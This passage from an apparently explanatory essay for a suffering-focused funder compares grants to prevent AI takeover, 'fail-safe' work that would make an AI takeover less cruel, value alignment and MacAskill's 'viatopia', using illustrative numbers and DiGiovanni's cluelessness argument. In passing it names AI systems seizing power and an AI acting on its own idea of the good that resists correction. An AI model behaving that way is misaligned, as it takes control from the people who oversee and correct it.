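MacAskill suggests that governments could give AI systems welfare rights and a right to payment for their work. This would slow things down by making AI labour more expensive. It would also set a norm of treating AI systems well and reduce their own reasons to seize power. But he notes that giving them too many rights too early could make loss of control more likely, and that the rules would penalise the countries that followed them unless others joined.

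### Work that helps with or without control

Training an AI to want good things, which Forethought calls value-alignment, could help whether humans or an AI end up in power. If humans stay in control, AI advisers with good character might push back against a ruler's worst ideas, which would raise w. If an AI takes over, one that cares about others might let people keep a flourishing society on Earth and might not fill the rest of space with torture, which would lower L.

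Suppose such a programme cuts L by 2% and raises w in severe futures from 0.10 to 0.15. It gains 0.040 + 0.029 = 0.069 units, more than ordinary prevention gains in the example. A rise in p of about 1.2 points would cancel this gain, which is a real danger because an AI that acts on its own idea of the good may resist correction. MacAskill doubts that companies will build AI systems that are uncertain about morality and try to do whatever is best. Companies want predictable models that avoid controversy. An AI with roughly human values could also produce the near misses that worry Gloor and Tomasik.

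### Aiming for a good position instead of a destination

MacAskill has since proposed a single aim for the varied measures above. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a society in transition that is well placed to end up close to the best future it could have. He compares aiming for it to moving to higher ground when lost in the wilderness, which makes sense before anyone knows where to go. He contrasts it with designing a perfect society, which people have always got wrong, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

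His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes very little risk of catastrophe, the ability to coordinate and trade, people who are able and motivated to reflect on their values, and a wide variety of possible futures kept open. In the terms used here, a viatopia would have a low p, a high a and a high w. Since a and w multiply, someone who accepts the example has a reason to prefer the whole list to any one item on it.

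The idea has two weaknesses for a funder focused on suffering. First, preserving a wide variety of futures preserves terrible ones too, and such a funder would like to rule some of them out permanently. Second, the list asks for arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. That stability would itself be a mild lock-in, and if the arrangements left out animals and digital minds, it would protect that mistake as well.

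Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the case for funding such work. The paper divides an action's impact into its effect on the probability of an existential catastrophe and its effect on how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than AI failure, but prevention belongs mostly in the first part, and lowering D or raising a and w belongs in the second. Fail-safe work appears in neither, because the formula measures value relative to the catastrophe and so treats the catastrophe's own value as fixed. That simplification is reasonable for people who mostly want a wonderful future, but a funder trying to limit suffering needs a third part for how bad a catastrophe would be.

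The paper also describes a case where the two parts conflict. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% chance of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but would lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Someone who looks only at the risk of catastrophe would choose to create the government, even though that is the worse choice overall.

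Prevention programmes can involve the same trade-off. Suppose a safety plan lowers p by one percentage point by putting all advanced AI under one agency. If this raises the chance that a human-controlled future is severe from 20% to just under 20.4%, the whole gain of 0.056 disappears. A funder should check for this before paying for any plan that makes AI safer by giving fewer people control of it.

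*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* argues that people have written fairly little to justify the shift towards such work, apart from a paper by MacAskill, and suggests that the shift may be partly sociological. A new topic can attract people for reasons unrelated to its importance. But this criticism is weaker for someone who counts only suffering, since the usual case for preventing extinction rests heavily on the good things that survival would make possible.

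### Whether the estimates are too arbitrary to act on

A reader may suspect that someone could get any answer they liked by choosing the inputs. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, develops a much stronger version of this worry. He argues that because people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, a problem he calls unawareness, they can't compare the expected value of any two strategies once they count all the effects.

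DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument in three premises, which in simplified form are:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no basis for expecting this of either action.
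3. Their understanding is that coarse.

He concludes that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any action to any other. This would apply to both prevention and fail-safe work.

The running example assumes that a fifth of the human-controlled futures that prevention adds are severe. If the true share were about half, prevention would gain nothing, and at 60% it would add 0.020 units of suffering. A funder might find plausible arguments for both 20% and 60%, with no principled way to weigh them. If the funder settled on 30% because it felt about right, the resulting recommendation would rest on a guess.

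Leaving the decision to better-informed successors helps only if their choices will on balance make things better for every being they affect, and whether they will is another judgement about the whole future. *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* asks whether optimistic judgements about reducing extinction risk come from something that tends to produce true beliefs or from evolution, which could favour beliefs that encourage people to have children. The essay leaves the question open. If evolution is the source, a funder should be a little suspicious of the intuition that humanity's survival must be good.

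DiGiovanni collects the main replies and answers them:

- People have to choose something, so they may as well go with their best guess. He answers that being forced to choose doesn't supply an impartial reason for either choice.
- The effects nobody knows about probably cancel out. He answers that discovering one new effect should change people's beliefs about the others, and there is no reason to expect the changes to balance exactly.
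- Good forecasters beat chance on hard political questions, so guesses about the long-term future should be slightly better than chance too. He answers that nobody has direct evidence of this, and that such guesses may track biases in which possibilities occur to people.
- Everyday decisions involve the same kind of ignorance, yet people aren't clueless about those. He answers that people understand everyday problems much better, and have far less history of discovering some fact that reverses the conclusion.

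The last reply seems the most promising, because it is hard to say exactly where ordinary ignorance becomes a reason to suspend judgement. DiGiovanni's test is whether the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and some comparisons here do worse on it than others. The case for prevention compares two entire civilisations, one run by people and one by AI systems. The case for fail-safe work compares an AI civilisation with a slightly less cruel version of itself, so the two sides share many of the unknowns. He would still say that side effects, such as a safeguard that changes which AI system takes over, could outweigh the difference. That may be right, but such side effects are a weaker reason to suspend judgement than not knowing whether human rule is better than AI rule.

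A commenter on his summary still doubts that the dangers of promoting wisdom, cooperation and altruism could outweigh the obvious benefits. The commenter hasn't yet written up the argument, but many people probably share the intuition, which supports the measures in the previous sections more than prevention.

DiGiovanni also points out that people who reject his conclusion should act differently depending on where they think it goes wrong. Someone who thinks it is fine to set aside effects they can't assess should arguably work on nearer problems, where most of the effects are visible. For a funder concerned with suffering, that could mean farmed animals today. Someone who thinks people should form a best guess about everything has to include strange considerations as well as familiar ones. Someone who agrees that guesses are arbitrary but thinks caution is still justified might save the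 money until they know more, though money for fail-safes has to be spent before a failure to be of any use.

Even if DiGiovanni is entirely right, people would still have reasons to be honest, keep promises and be kind, because his argument concerns only impartial reasons based on total consequences.

### Choosing across a range of estimates

A funder who isn't persuaded to give up but isn't confident in any single set of numbers can look for choices that do reasonably well across many sets. The next table adds a third grant of the same size, which moves half a percentage point of probability from severe human-controlled futures to mild ones, perhaps by making coups harder. Its effect is invented, like those of the other grants.

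| Case | Prevention | Fail-safe work | Fewer severe futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| L = 3 | −0.014 | 0.024 | 0.076 |
| L = 100 | 0.956 | 0.800 | 0.076 |
| Half the futures prevention adds are severe | −0.001 | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| u = 0.7 in severe futures | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.022 |

Fail-safe work helps in every row and is best or close to best in all but L = 3. The grant that makes severe futures rarer also helps in every row. It is the safest choice for someone who suspects that AI rule would contain little suffering, but a poor one for someone who thinks it would contain a great deal. Prevention does best when L is very high and can do slight harm when L is low.

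In a simple average of the rows, the L = 100 case would determine the result. That may be right if the funder really gives this case a fifth of the probability, but not if they included it only to see what would happen. A funder who gives L = 100 a probability of 5% and L = 3 the other 95% has an average L of 7.85. Prevention then gains 0.035 and fail-safe work gains 0.063.

The gains also apply only to the next grant of each kind, and later grants usually achieve less. If a second fail-safe grant cut L by only 2%, it would gain 0.040 in the worked example, less than a first grant for either alternative. Someone with enough money for three grants should therefore probably fund one of each, and someone with enough for one should check what other funders have already paid for.

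All of this depends on the assumption that a grant can cut L by 4%, so that is the number to investigate first. If the true figure is 2%, fail-safe work ranks last in the worked example. The size of the cut is partly a technical question, unlike the character of rulers in the distant future. A small grant could pay researchers to test whether an AI system that fails its main safety checks switches to a backup goal, and whether that goal survives further training. The results could rule out measures that fail even in today's systems before anyone pays for the larger programme, though they would not show what a superintelligence would do.
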